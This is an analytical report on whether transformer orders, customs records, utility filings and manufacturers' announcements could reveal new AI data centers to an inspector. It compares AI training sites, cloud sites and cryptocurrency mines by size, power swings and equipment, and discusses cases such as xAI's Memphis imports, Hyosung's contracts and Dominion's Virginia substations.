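A cryptocurrency mine runs thousands of machines that guess solutions to a numerical puzzle, and its owner earns new coins when a guess succeeds. The US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists 137 US mines. The agency found maximum power figures for 101 of them, totaling 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each on average. Two mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, may each need up to 500 MW.

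No newer official count exists. EIA started a mandatory survey of miners in early 2024 but withdrew it that March, during legal proceedings with mining companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), which uses the 2024 figures, reports that EIA has since launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centers and plans mandatory surveys.

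Requests to connect to the Texas grid give a better idea of what miners might order next. The Congressional Research Service reports that by December 2025 the state's main grid operator was tracking about 226 GW of large loads, 73% of it for data centers and 9% for mines. Many of these projects will never be built, but the ratio of mines to data centers is still useful. If US transformer orders followed it, mines would buy about 2.6 GVA a year, compared with 21 GVA for data centers in the middle estimate. The true figure for mines is probably lower, because Texas attracts more mining than most states.

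The value a buyer puts on transformer losses doesn't distinguish mines from AI sites. EIA assumes mines use about 80% of their maximum power on average, close to the estimate for AI training. Spare transformers are slightly better evidence. Mining machines cost far less per megawatt than AI chips, so a miner loses less money during an outage and has less reason to pay for a spare. But some AI developers also cut back on redundancy.

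Cryptocurrency miners are also unusually willing to switch off when electricity is scarce. A Texas program for flexible customers had enrolled up to 1,530 MW by early 2024, and miners were major participants. The grid operator would have a record of a miner's offer to switch off, but a transformer maker would have no reason to know about it.

### Cloud sites and mixed use

An ordinary cloud data center serves many customers whose demands don't coincide, so its total load usually changes gradually. A data center training a large AI model keeps its chips busy for months. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the average power of a training server at 70 to 80% of its rated maximum.

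But AI sites also run inference, in which a trained model answers users. Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues (2026) note in *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* that inference follows user demand more closely than training does. A site that mostly runs inference may therefore have a daily load curve closer to a cloud site's than to a training cluster's. An operator can also mix AI, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining in one building and change the proportions later.

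Grid planners have started to ask customers what their computing sites are for. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued an alert telling planners to collect this information. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists traditional computing and storage, AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining as examples, and suggests giving percentages for mixed sites. An inspector would want almost exactly this information, but the answers go to the planners, not to transformer makers. Customers could also give false answers, and NERC won't penalize companies that ignore the recommended actions.

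### Why AI training makes power demand swing

In a large training run, each chip works on its share of a calculation and then exchanges results with the others before the next step. The chips draw more power while calculating and less while waiting. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes three typical patterns: dips while the chips synchronize, bursts of work separated by short idle periods, and a sustained square wave. Power can also ripple faster, 5 to 30 times a second, during the high-power part of the cycle.

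*Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that demand can jump by up to 70% of an AI data center's power rating at the start of a training cycle. For a 200 MW campus, that would be up to 140 MW. Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently, so their small variations mostly cancel out.

Grid operators have already seen similar behavior from computing sites. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the alert followed sudden load reductions and significant oscillations that occurred within seconds. But a sudden change doesn't prove that a site runs AI. In July 2024, after a fault on a 230 kV line, several data centers switched to backup power, taking about 1.5 GW of load off the grid, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Cloud sites also have these backup systems. Steel mills cause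 large, fast swings as well, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes an official at Texas RE, the state's grid reliability body, comparing AI data centers to steel mills.

A more basic problem is that the swings begin only once the site is running, perhaps years after its owner ordered the transformers. The swings can help identify an order only if the buyer asks for a transformer built to withstand them.

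### What the swings do to an intake transformer

There is some reason to expect buyers to ask. *From Barrier to Bridge* warns that fast oscillations put thermal and electrical stress on transformers. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI also warned in 2025 that AI power swings can physically damage grid infrastructure, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. But the most prominent concern is metal fatigue in generator turbines. A rough calculation suggests an ordinary intake transformer can withstand the swings fairly well.

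The force on a transformer's windings grows with the square of the current, as Virginia Transformer's *When Industrial Systems Push the Grid* explains. If a site's load alternates every few seconds between 30% and 100% of its transformer's rating, each upward swing therefore multiplies the force by about 11. However, a power transformer must also survive short circuits, and a short circuit at 11 times the rated current produces about 120 times the full-load force. Even under a steady load, the force on the windings of a 60 Hz transformer pulses 120 times a second. The load swings vary the strength of this vibration but don't raise it above its normal full-load level.

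Heating is also manageable. The average of the squared load is

$$\frac{0.3^2 + 1^2}{2} = 0.545,$$

compared with 0.4225 for a steady load of 65%, which delivers the same energy. For a transformer with 400 kW of load loss at full load, the average loss rises from 169 to 218 kW, which is still far below what its cooling system can handle. The windings take minutes to heat up and the oil takes hours, so their temperatures barely follow swings that last seconds. Starting and stopping whole training runs causes slower thermal cycles, and Virginia Transformer warns that such cycles gradually make the winding structure less stiff. But a solar farm's transformer goes through a thermal cycle every day.

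The tap changer probably won't wear out much faster either. Its controller normally waits half a minute or more before correcting the voltage, so most swings end before it acts. Slower changes in load could add some operations, and a cautious buyer might ask for a tap changer that needs less maintenance, but so might a utility with a rapidly varying industrial customer.

Voltage flicker, the flickering of lights when the voltage varies, mainly affects the data center's neighbors. People are most sensitive to it at around nine cycles a second, which is within the range of the faster AI ripples. Its severity depends largely on the strength of the grid at the connection point, so changing the intake transformer would do little to reduce it.

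Harmonics affect transformer design, but their frequencies are higher than the grid's, while the power swings from AI training are much slower. Virginia Transformer recommends building data-center transformers to handle harmonics because the sites contain so much electronics. This applies to cloud servers as well as AI chips, and mining machines also have electronic power supplies. A strict harmonic requirement therefore suggests an electronic load but doesn't show that the load is for AI. Dhakal and colleagues find good evidence for how harmonics heat and age transformers, but most of the studies they reviewed didn't measure transformers at very large data centers.

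### What grid rules and standards ask for

The new rules and proposals mostly concern how the whole site behaves. In its alert, NERC recommends collecting ramp rates and backup settings, building computer models of each site, and installing recorders. Transformers come up mainly as equipment to test before the site starts operating. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* (2026) notes that a separate NERC guideline from the same month addresses rapid load changes and oscillations but is voluntary.

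IEEE's *Data Centers* (2026), a summary of feedback on which new standards the industry needs, proposes limits on ramps and oscillations, including "AI / ML cycling control or suppression". Engineers would check compliance partly through measurements at the grid connection. The summary doesn't propose a new standard for the high-voltage transformer, and an owner could meet the limits with batteries or software instead.

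Transformer engineers are still discussing whether AI sites need special designs. Rolles, Quintanilla and colleagues (2026) wrote *Special Report for SC A2 Power Transformers and Reactors* to prepare for discussion at a conference of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. They ask whether future standards should include conditions at very large data centers or whether operators should manage those conditions themselves. The AI data-center paper they summarize is about dry-type transformers, which use solid insulation instead of oil and are usually much smaller than intake units. CIGRE's *Dry Type Transformers Life Cycle Management* sets up a working group whose topics include mechanical stress from highly fluctuating loads. The group's final draft is due at the end of 2029.

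Private specifications may be ahead of the public ones. Hitachi Energy said in October 2025 that it was working with OpenAI on grid connections and transformers for very large data centers, and that chips starting and stopping in parallel put significant stress on equipment inside and outside a site. A buyer's specification of how many large load swings an intake transformer must withstand each day would be unusually good evidence of AI training, but so far there is no public sign that specifying this has become normal practice.

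### Batteries, capacitors and synchronous condensers

Other equipment can absorb the power swings before they reach the intake transformer. Capacitors and batteries in the racks can supply short bursts of power, and software can limit how quickly the chips' demand changes. Larger systems can do the same for a whole site. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) combines several types of storage, and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) uses power electronics.

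Orders for such equipment might reveal an AI site, but ordinary large batteries are weak evidence because solar developers and grid operators buy them too. The ratio of energy to power is more informative. Covering a 140 MW drop for 10 seconds takes only 0.4 megawatt-hours, while a typical four-hour grid battery of the same power stores 560 megawatt-hours. A solar farm would have little reason to buy storage that can deliver 140 MW but runs out within a minute. Such storage could still be for grid frequency control, and many cloud data centers also have backup batteries that last only a few minutes.

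Synchronous condensers are large spinning machines that produce no energy but help hold voltage steady. With a flywheel attached, they also resist sudden changes in frequency. ABB (2025) announced orders for 27 of these machines from VoltaGrid, the company due to run the generators at the Shackelford County site, for AI projects in the United States. ABB (2026) then announced 35 more for data-center power projects worldwide. VoltaGrid specializes in on-site power, so its name is a better clue to an order's purpose than the type of machine. Grid operators also buy condensers for general stability, especially where wind and solar farms have replaced conventional power stations.

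These condenser orders are hard to match with intake transformers, because a site that runs only on VoltaGrid's generators may not have any. The condenser orders may also come too late to help, since an inspector might see the transformer order long before them. VoltaGrid placed its first condenser orders in the first nine months of 2025, with deliveries due to start that December, while a large transformer often takes years to deliver.

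The lack of a companion order proves very little, because capacitors inside the racks can arrive with the computing equipment, and software controls don't appear in the power-equipment supply chain.

### 800-volt supply and solid-state transformers

Newer designs use an 800-volt supply inside the building to keep the current manageable as racks draw more power. A one-megawatt rack would need about 21,000 amperes at 48 volts but only 1,250 at 800. Ordinary cloud racks use much less power, so an order for 800-volt rack equipment would be strong evidence of AI.

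Solid-state transformers are one way to provide this supply. Their electronics convert the grid's alternating current to a much higher frequency, so the transformer core can be much smaller for the same power. They then convert the output to direct current. One unit could take medium voltage from the site's cables and deliver 800 volts, replacing both a pad-mounted transformer and a rectifier.

The technology was still at an early stage in late 2025. SA Instrumentation & Control's *Supporting the AI boom with power architecture* (2025) describes Hitachi Energy as developing equipment for the 800-volt design Nvidia had announced. Hitachi Energy said it had worked on solid-state concepts for years but still needed to compare their cost with that of conventional transformers. In March 2026, IEEE gave planning for the whole chip-to-grid chain the lowest of three priority levels for new standards.

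The intake transformer can stay the same. Distributing all of a 200 MW campus's power at 800 volts would require 250,000 amperes, so the campus has to carry power between buildings at a higher voltage. Orders for the new equipment could confirm that a site runs AI, but they would go to different suppliers and probably come later. Solid-state transformers alone would be weaker evidence, since fast chargers for electric vehicles can also use them.

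### Site size as evidence of AI

Size is probably the best evidence of AI that a transformer order can provide. According to *From Barrier to Bridge*, AI training campuses range from 300 MW to 10 GW, and some facilities of 2 GW are already partly operational. Hitachi Energy's chief executive recalled data centers asking for 10 to 30 MW before the AI boom. The largest cryptocurrency mines that EIA names need at most 500 MW each.

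The load above which a site is more likely than not to be for AI is uncertain. The nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) says many new large loads are between 500 MW and 1.5 GW, but it groups AI clusters with other data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Cloud companies also build several data centers on one campus, and their combined load may be large even if most of the computing isn't AI.

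The table uses invented numbers to show how a size cutoff might work for 100 new computing sites.

| Site size | AI | Cloud | Mines | Share that is AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 MW | 15 | 25 | 6 | 33% |
| 100–300 MW | 20 | 13 | 3 | 56% |
| Above 300 MW | 15 | 2 | 1 | 83% |

If an inspector flagged only sites above 300 MW, 83% of the flagged sites would be AI sites, but the inspector would miss 35 of the 50 AI sites. An analyst using the same threshold to estimate total AI capacity would miss a much smaller share. If the AI sites in the three rows averaged 50, 180 and 800 MW, the 15 largest would contain 73% of the AI capacity. A developer trying to hide would presumably choose smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of around 10 MW could also belong to a mine or a continuously operating factory.

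Even for a large site, the inspector has to work out its size from the order. If a developer splits the six 84 MVA units for a 300 MW campus between two makers, or builds the campus in stages, each order may look like one for a 150 MW site.

Public figures for a site's power don't always solve this problem because, as IEEE notes, a data center's stated megawatts may mean its connected load, peak demand, average demand or something else. A site's total power, including cooling and other overhead, is typically 1.3 to 1.4 times that of its computing equipment. A "300 MW" site might therefore have 300 MW of computing equipment, or only about 215 MW if the figure includes overhead.

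## What shipping records, permits and company announcements show

A transformer's specification rarely shows who will use it, but the buyer's name or delivery address sometimes does. The manufacturer usually knows both. Outsiders have to look for them in customs data, company announcements and regulators' files, each of which covers only part of an order.

### Customs codes and bills of lading

Importers declare transformers under codes from the Harmonized System, a list of goods that nearly all customs authorities use. For oil-filled transformers, the code depends only on capacity. Code 8504.21 covers units up to 650 kilovolt-amperes (kVA), 8504.22 covers 650 to 10,000 kVA (10 MVA), and 8504.23 covers everything larger. The last code therefore includes a 12 MVA rectifier transformer for an electrolyzer plant, an 84 MVA unit for a data center and a 750 MVA unit for a power station. US import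 statistics count units above 100 MVA separately, but they have no category for end use either.

Bills of lading, which are carriers' receipts for shipments, add the names of the companies involved. Several companies sell access to the US records. One of them, ImportGenius, lists each shipment's importer, supplier, arrival date, country of origin, weight, quantity and a description of the goods. The description can be little more than the tariff wording. For example, one entry for the supplier Sunten Electric describes dry-type transformers above 500 kVA in wooden cases.

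The importer's name is therefore the main clue, but for many transformers it never appears in public records. The public US records come from ships' cargo manifests, so they don't cover imports by truck or train. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* lists Canada and Mexico, along with South Korea, as the biggest suppliers of high-power transformers for AI data centers. Importers can also ask US customs to keep their names confidential. Transformers made in American factories have no import records, though imports were expected to supply 80% of large units for US power plants and transmission in 2025, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*.

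Even when a shipping record names a recipient, that company may not be the final customer. Panjiva's *Cte Tech Co., Ltd*, a page of trade data on a Korean supplier, lists several 2025 shipments to Hyundai Power Transformers, a transformer maker. If the goods were parts, the finished transformers could have gone to many customers, and the import record would not identify them.

### The transformers behind xAI's Memphis site

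Import records have revealed at least one AI company's transformer purchases. Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* examined customs data from Datamyne, a trade-data service, and found at least eight shipments of Chinese transformers to CTC Property LLC, an affiliate of Elon Musk's xAI that manages the Colossus data center in Memphis. Starting in October 2024, CTC Property imported 2,218 metric tons of oil-filled, three-phase transformers in 1,069 packages. Some units were above 10,000 kVA and others between 650 and 10,000 kVA. The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* reports that the transformers came from Shanghai.

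The two size bands are the same as those of the tariff codes, so the records probably contained nothing more precise about capacity. Weight is a poor substitute, because the 2,218 tons could be 13 or 14 transformers like the 300 MVA unit that the U.S. Department of Energy lists at 170 tons, with a total capacity of around 4,000 MVA, or more than 300 pad-mounted units of 2.5 MVA and about 7 tons each, with a total of around 800 MVA. The number of packages doesn't help either, because a large transformer travels with its radiators, bushings and other parts in separate crates.

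The analysis showed that a company tied to xAI had imported a large quantity of Chinese transformers. It didn't identify the manufacturer or confirm that anyone installed the units in Memphis. Oligarch Watch writes that xAI built Colossus with the transformers, which is likely but doesn't follow from import records alone. xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies" to The Daily Beast and did not respond to Oligarch Watch.

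The search also seems to have started from a name already linked to xAI. According to Ithildin, an anonymous website and so a weak source, xAI leased the Memphis building through CTC Property. Anyone who knows this can look up CTC Property's imports in minutes. An inspector searching for an undeclared site would have to start with a list of transformer importers and find out why each unfamiliar company bought them. The name "CTC Property" would offer little help because it sounds like a real-estate firm, and a careful buyer could set up a company with no public link to the site.

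Shipping records also come too late to give the early warning that makes transformer orders attractive, because a unit arrives at the end of the wait. According to a letter to Musk from the US congressman Frank Pallone (Pallone (2026)), xAI began construction in Memphis in June 2024. That was at least four months before the first of these shipments.

### What a count of imports can show

Most public import data gives totals without company names. One widely repeated figure is that US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. Tom's Hardware attributes the figure to Wood Mackenzie data cited by Bloomberg (2026) but doesn't define "high-power".

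The 8,000 units from China can't all be large power transformers. At 100 MVA each, they would total 800 GVA, about four times the middle estimate of 197 GVA for the whole country's annual orders. Even at an average of 25 MVA, they would total 200 GVA in ten months from China alone. Most of the units must be much smaller than 25 MVA.

China's overall exports are also mostly small units. *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026) reports an average price of 205,000 yuan, or about $28,200, per transformer exported in 2025. At the Indian contract price of roughly $5,000 per MVA, that would buy less than 6 MVA of capacity, and small units cost more per MVA, so the actual capacity would be lower still.

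A count like this would barely rise even if the orders an inspector cares about boomed. Suppose 7,840 of the 8,000 transformers were 2.5 MVA units and 160 were 100 MVA units. The 160 large units would have a combined capacity of 16 GVA, not far below the others' 19.6 GVA. If imports of the large units doubled, the count would rise by only 2%.

It also doesn't show who bought the transformers. Ground News' *Report Finds US AI Data Centers Rely on Chinese Power Gear*, a news aggregator's summary, attributes the same 8,000 units to "US utilities", while Wood Mackenzie's own analysis points to data centers.

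If that is right, the country of origin is better evidence than the count. The earlier estimate was that data centers directly order 15% of large-transformer capacity in the United States. If they were also five times as likely as other buyers to choose a Chinese unit, which is only a guess, Chinese origin would raise the probability that a large transformer is for a data center from 15% to 47%. An on-load tap changer changes that probability much less.

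### Hyosung's contracts and other announcements

Manufacturers sometimes announce what their transformers will be used for. In September 2026 the Korean company Hyosung Heavy Industries said it had contracts with two US technology companies for transformers at new AI data centers, one in the north of the country and one in the south. Evertiq's *Hyosung secures $287 million US orders for UHV transformers* (2026) gives $163 million for 765 kV equipment and $124 million for 345 kV units. Lee (2026), in *Hyosung Heavy Industries secures $277 mil. in US Big Tech orders*, reports a slightly lower dollar value for the same contracts, probably because of a different exchange rate. Hyosung said the sites were for AI, which no specification would show, but it did not name the buyers or give the addresses.

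An inspector relying on the specification might have discarded the larger contract. Utilities normally use 765 kV transformers to link that voltage to another transmission voltage. A project list from Hyosung's US subsidiary, HICO America (2024), includes single-phase 765/345 kV autotransformers for Korea. If the new units are similar, a rule that excludes autotransformers would remove an order placed for an AI data center. In this case, the buyer's identity is much better evidence of the order's purpose than the transformer's winding design.

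The Korean press gives more detail about the contracts, but not enough to estimate their capacity. *조현준의 美 전력 승부 통했다...효성重, 빅테크 2곳서 3865억 수주* (전, 2026) reports that deliveries of the 345 kV units run until August 2028 and deliveries of the 765 kV equipment until February 2029. The 765 kV contract, worth 220 billion won, also includes reactors, which help control the voltage on long lines but don't supply power to customers.

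A similar contract allows a rough estimate of the number of units. HD Hyundai Electric, another Korean maker, sold a Texas utility 24 transformers and reactors rated at 765 kV for about 277.8 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supply Contract for Extra High Voltage Transformers and Reactors*. At that average price, Hyosung's contract would buy about 19 units, but how many of them are transformers isn't public.

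The contracts may not be easy to find in import records either. 전 explains that Hyosung's US sales subsidiary won the projects and then ordered the equipment from its parent. If the units come from Korea, the bill of lading may list the subsidiary as the importer instead of the technology company.

This much disclosure is fairly common among Korean manufacturers, largely because their stock exchange requires large listed companies to report any single supply contract worth at least 2.5% of the previous year's sales. Hyosung's two contracts were worth 2.79% and 3.69%. Hyosung's threshold is about 149 billion won, or $107 million. At $25,000 per MVA, the high price assumed earlier, that would buy about 4,300 MVA, enough intake transformers for a campus of almost 3 GW. All but the very largest data-center orders could therefore stay below the threshold.

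Companies announce some contracts, often with little detail about the customer. *LS Electric wins $94m US AI data center equipment deal* (Lim, 2026) reports a contract for power distribution systems at a US AI data center. HD Hyundai's framework agreement with an unnamed technology company, worth up to 1.12 trillion won, is split almost evenly between distribution equipment and higher-voltage power equipment. The customer will place orders in stages as construction proceeds, according to *HD현대일렉, 글로벌 빅테크 기업에 1.1조 규모 전력인프라 공급* (이, 2026).

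Manufacturers often withhold the names of utilities that buy from them, so an unnamed buyer isn't a sign of a data center. HD Hyundai sold 173 billion won of 765 kV equipment to a buyer that Asia Business Daily describes only as a major utility in the central United States. Hyosung won a $540 million order in February 2026 from a buyer that Transformer Technology's *Hyosung to Supply Ultra-High-Voltage Transformers for $540M U.S. Project* (2026) calls a major US transmission grid operator.

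Hyosung has more to gain from mentioning AI than its customers do. Lee reports that the company raised its 2026 order target from 8.4 trillion to 12 trillion won, and that it set up a data-center business team of engineers from several product lines in the same month it announced the contracts. Investors who believe in the AI boom will like both moves. Hyosung's customers may not want competitors to know where they are building or how they got scarce equipment. When Bloomberg asked companies about equipment shortages and where they buy, most declined to comment.

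Nothing suggests that Hyosung's description is false, but it covers only a small part of the company's business. The two contracts make up about 4% of the roughly 9.7 trillion won in orders the company had received in 2026 by mid-September. Other orders may also be for data centers, directly or through utilities, even if Hyosung hasn't said so.

Press coverage creates the opposite error. Financial News (2026) attributes Hyosung's February order from the grid operator partly to rising power demand from AI data centers. That may be a real reason the grid needs the equipment, but an inspector who searched news articles for transformers and AI would wrongly flag this order, which is for a general transmission network.

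### Utility filings in Virginia

Regulators' files can reveal a site's location and use years before its transformers arrive. In Virginia, utilities need state approval for new high-voltage lines and have to explain why they want them. Dominion applied in September 2024 to build Centreport, a 230/34.5 kV substation in Stafford County. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) approved the project and describes its main purpose as serving a new data center for an unnamed "Customer". Connecting the data center to either of the two nearest substations would overload that substation's transformers. Dominion expects to finish by July 2027 and to spend about $16.4 million on the substation work.

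The maker of Centreport's transformers would see an order from Dominion with the same voltages as Edsall's. Dominion's name alone suggests an ordinary utility purchase, but an inspector who also had the delivery address could find the Commission's file and learn that the substation is mainly for a data center. So when a utility places the order, the address can be much more informative than the buyer's name.

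The filing may even come before the order. If the transformers take 80 to 120 weeks to arrive, Dominion would have to order them between March and December 2025 to receive them by July 2027, and its application had been public since September 2024. If they take three years, Dominion would have had to order them before it applied.

A larger project shows that utilities don't always buy the intake transformers. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Order for Notice and Hearing* (2024) covers Meadowville, a plan to connect "Customers A and B" in Chesterfield County. Dominion received requests for about 800 MW there in 2022 and 2023 and wants the project in service by the end of 2028. Dominion proposed four switching stations but only one substation. Switching stations connect and isolate lines at one voltage, so they normally contain no step-down transformers. Two of them would be on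 Customer A's land, and Customer A would connect its campus to structures just outside the fence of one. Customer A therefore probably has to buy its own intake transformers, and an inspector who checked only Dominion's orders would miss them.

The order places Customer A's property west of Discovery Drive, next to an existing 230 kV line. County land records presumably list the owner, but it could be a company as obscure as CTC Property.

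The Virginia documents identify both projects' customers as data centers but don't show whether those data centers will run AI. Centreport is also meant to support load growth in the surrounding area, so some of its capacity may go to other customers. Some sites don't need this kind of filing. An off-grid campus like the one planned in Shackelford County, for example, may not need a new transmission line.

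Off-grid sites do need generators, so their air permits might be a substitute. But permits can come after the equipment, and an inspector who relied on them would have missed many of the turbines at Colossus, which xAI put in a former factory. Pallone writes that the site had at least 16 gas turbines by mid-June 2024, with a combined capacity of about 105 MW, and that many of its turbines came online without air permits.

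### China and other countries that publish less

Few of these methods would work in China. A Chinese company that buys a Chinese-made transformer creates no import record, and China's customs agency publishes export totals, which don't cover domestic deliveries. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that around 3,000 companies work in the country's transformer industry. Most of them presumably make small units, but an inspector would first have to find out which ones make large units.

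State Grid, China's largest grid operator, publishes the winners of many of its equipment tenders. Most US utilities don't do this. But a Chinese technology company can buy directly from a manufacturer, and a government that wanted to hide an AI cluster could keep the transformer purchases out of public tenders. A listed Chinese manufacturer might still announce a large contract, as Korean manufacturers do, unless the state told it not to.

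Other countries disclose only some details. South Korea's stock exchange publishes large contracts but not small ones. Many governments, including those in the European Union, publish trade totals without naming individual importers. An analyst may therefore learn more about a Korean transformer bound for Texas than about one bound for Germany. Differences between countries in the number of disclosed orders would partly reflect how much each country publishes.

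### What only the manufacturer can supply

Even in the United States and South Korea, none of the main cases gives the number of transformers or their exact ratings.

| | xAI imports | Hyosung contracts | Centreport | Meadowville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely buyer of the transformers | CTC Property LLC | Two unnamed technology companies | Dominion | Dominion and at least one customer |
| Location | Memphis, inferred from the importer | Northern and southern US | Stafford County, with a mapped route | Chesterfield County, with a mapped route |
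| Stated use | None | AI data centers | Data center and local load | Two data centers |
| Size | Two capacity bands and a total weight | Voltages and price | Voltages | About 800 MW |
| Number and exact ratings | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

A manufacturer could fill in the last row from its order book. It could also supply the delivery address, the contract date and any later changes, even for domestic orders and orders too small for a stock exchange announcement. HICO America's list of past projects already gives the country, rating, type, quantity and year of each delivery without identifying the customer. The same list could be very useful to an inspector if it also included addresses and undelivered orders.

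The manufacturer may still not know the transformers' final use. For Centreport, it would have the address and the ratings, but the link to a data center appears in Dominion's application. An inspector would need both the manufacturer's records and the application, and would have to combine order records from several manufacturers to notice a campus that had split its order among them.

The US government may soon collect some of this information to protect the grid from sabotage and supply disruption. Executive Order 14420, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), lets the energy secretary require owners to identify and monitor certain foreign equipment they already have, and calls for recommendations on how to inventory it. The order explicitly covers substation transformers. The Department of Energy has until December 24, 2026,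 to publish rules clarifying which countries, companies and equipment are included, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026).

Such an inventory could help find sites that use Chinese transformers. It probably wouldn't include Hyosung's, because the order targets suppliers linked to countries under US arms embargoes or sanctions, or to other countries the government considers hostile. The order also excludes equipment for local distribution. Even a complete inventory of installed transformers would be years behind the manufacturers' order books.

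## Orders placed before their use is settled, and units moved between sites

A manufacturer can give an inspector the delivery address only if the buyer has chosen one. Because waits last several years, some buyers commit to a transformer, or to the factory time to build it, before they know where it will go. Others move transformers they already own, which creates no factory order.

### Factory slots and framework agreements

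A slot is factory time that a maker reserves for one customer, who can often choose the rating, voltages and destination later. According to Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026), developers often pay large premiums or buy slots well in advance, sometimes without a specific project.

The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that some utilities also pay for slots long before a project has approval, and that some buyers may book capacity with several suppliers at once. If a developer needs six transformers and reserves six slots at each of three makers, an inspector who treats reservations as orders would count 18 transformers. Twelve of those slots would later lapse or go to someone else.

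The gap between reservation and order can be long. Amprion, a German grid operator, reserved capacity at Hitachi Energy in September 2023 and signed contracts for four HVDC converter stations 15 months later, according to Hitachi Energy (2024). Amprion was always going to use that capacity for the grid, but a data-center developer could spend those 15 months finding a tenant, changing the site or selling the reservation.

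Framework agreements last longer and cover more units. The buyer and the maker agree on general terms, and the buyer orders individual transformers as its projects need them. Hitachi Energy (2025) announced such an agreement with the German utility E.ON, worth up to $700 million, for power and distribution transformers. The announcement gives no ratings, quantities or substations. Some of the units may supply data centers, and E.ON may not have known which ones when it signed. Sweden's grid operator has an agreement for transformers of up to 750 MVA, with deliveries from 2027 to 2032, according to Enlit World. A unit due in 2032 could serve a customer who hasn't yet asked for a connection.

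Such agreements will probably become more common. Hitachi Energy's chief executive said that the company adds transformer capacity only when it has customers to back the investment, and that buyers who still order one purchase at a time will be lucky to get a slot (McDonnell, 2026, *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing*). He also said technology companies are becoming willing to accept standardized equipment. Standardization should help with the shortage, but it also makes transformers easier to send to a different site.

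Sometimes one contract covers several uses. ON.energy, which makes backup power systems for data centers, signed a 5 GW transformer supply agreement for both data centers and renewable energy. The units will go to data-center campuses first, but the announcement doesn't specify the split between the two uses. The intended use of other early orders is much clearer. Reuters mentions a $312 million contract between the Korean maker LS Electric and a US utility for 525 kV transformers, all for one new data center in the Southeast, with deliveries from 2027 to 2029.

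Utilities also buy spares to keep in storage until a transformer fails. A spare that fits several substations may end up at any of them, so its order can't identify a particular customer. If one of those substations supplies a data center, the spare installed there may be older than the data center.

Data-center developers have a commercial reason to order transformers early. Many build for tenants, and they can offer power years sooner at a site with a finished substation than at one where the transformers still have to be ordered. The tenant may not decide whether the buildings will run AI until long after the manufacturer has filled the order.

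### Transformers bought for a tax deadline

US solar and wind developers have also bought transformers early to secure tax credits, which can cover 30% or more of a project's cost. A July 2025 law ends the credits for wind and solar farms that enter service after 2027, unless construction began by July 4, 2026. Under the IRS's *Notice 2025-42* (2025), construction can begin off site, when a factory starts making the farm's transformer, as long as the developer signed a binding contract before that work started.

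The IRS sets no minimum amount or cost for this work, but it doesn't count items that the seller normally keeps in stock. That exclusion doesn't cover custom step-up transformers, which, as Mondaq's *ITC Beginning of Construction Guidance* explains in discussing an earlier IRS notice, vendors don't hold in inventory. A custom design usually ties a transformer to a particular project, but this rule gives developers a reason to order one before choosing the project.

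Under the notice, a developer can sign a master contract for components and later assign some of them to the company that will own a particular farm. It can also start construction with one site in mind, move the equipment to another and still count the earlier work. In one of the agency's examples, a developer orders equipment for a solar or wind facility "at a location to be determined".

An early published version of the notice covered only transformers that raise the voltage to less than 69 kV, according to A&O Shearman's *Highlights of the new sections 45Y and 48E wind and solar*. That limit would have excluded most main transformers at large solar and wind farms, but the official version does not include it.

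The notice also pushed developers toward transformers by ending an easier way to qualify. Until September 2, 2025, they could qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost, for example on solar panels. St. John (2026) reports in *Solar and wind try to navigate Trump’s obstacle course for tax credits* that without that option, developers with early-stage projects had to sign costly contracts for custom components such as main power transformers. A federal judge struck down the guidance on June 6, 2026, but Hering and Errick (2026) note that developers then had less than a month to use the wider rules.

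By then the limit was factory capacity. A tax lawyer told PV Tech (*US solar developers are getting creative and risky*) that developers had mostly focused on power transformers, but makers could build only a limited number before the deadline. Some developers were trying to qualify with smaller medium-voltage transformers instead.

There is no public count of the transformers developers ordered for this reason, but the capacity of the qualifying projects gives a rough upper limit. Wood Mackenzie expected developers to secure credits for 216 to 240 GW of solar, measured as the panels' direct-current output, between mid-2024 and the deadline. St. John reports that 61% of this had qualified before July 2025, which leaves 84 to 94 GW for the final year. Foxtrot has 1.3 MW of panels for each megawatt it can send to the grid. At that ratio, and with 1.1 MVA of transformer capacity per megawatt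 sent to the grid, the final year's projects would need 71 to 79 GVA of main transformers.

That is more than a third of the 197 GVA in the middle estimate of annual US demand. Actual tax-driven orders must be lower, because developers could also qualify by starting work on site, and one transformer could qualify a project that needs several. Still, a burst of such orders would temporarily reduce data centers' share of new orders, even if data centers bought as many transformers as before.

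Most of the rush came well before July 2026. About 85% of the projects had qualified before December 2025, partly because stricter rules on foreign suppliers and financing applied to projects that started in 2026. But timing varied by company. OCI Energy, a Texas developer, started construction on six projects in 2025 and nine in the first five months of 2026, according to Hering and Errick.

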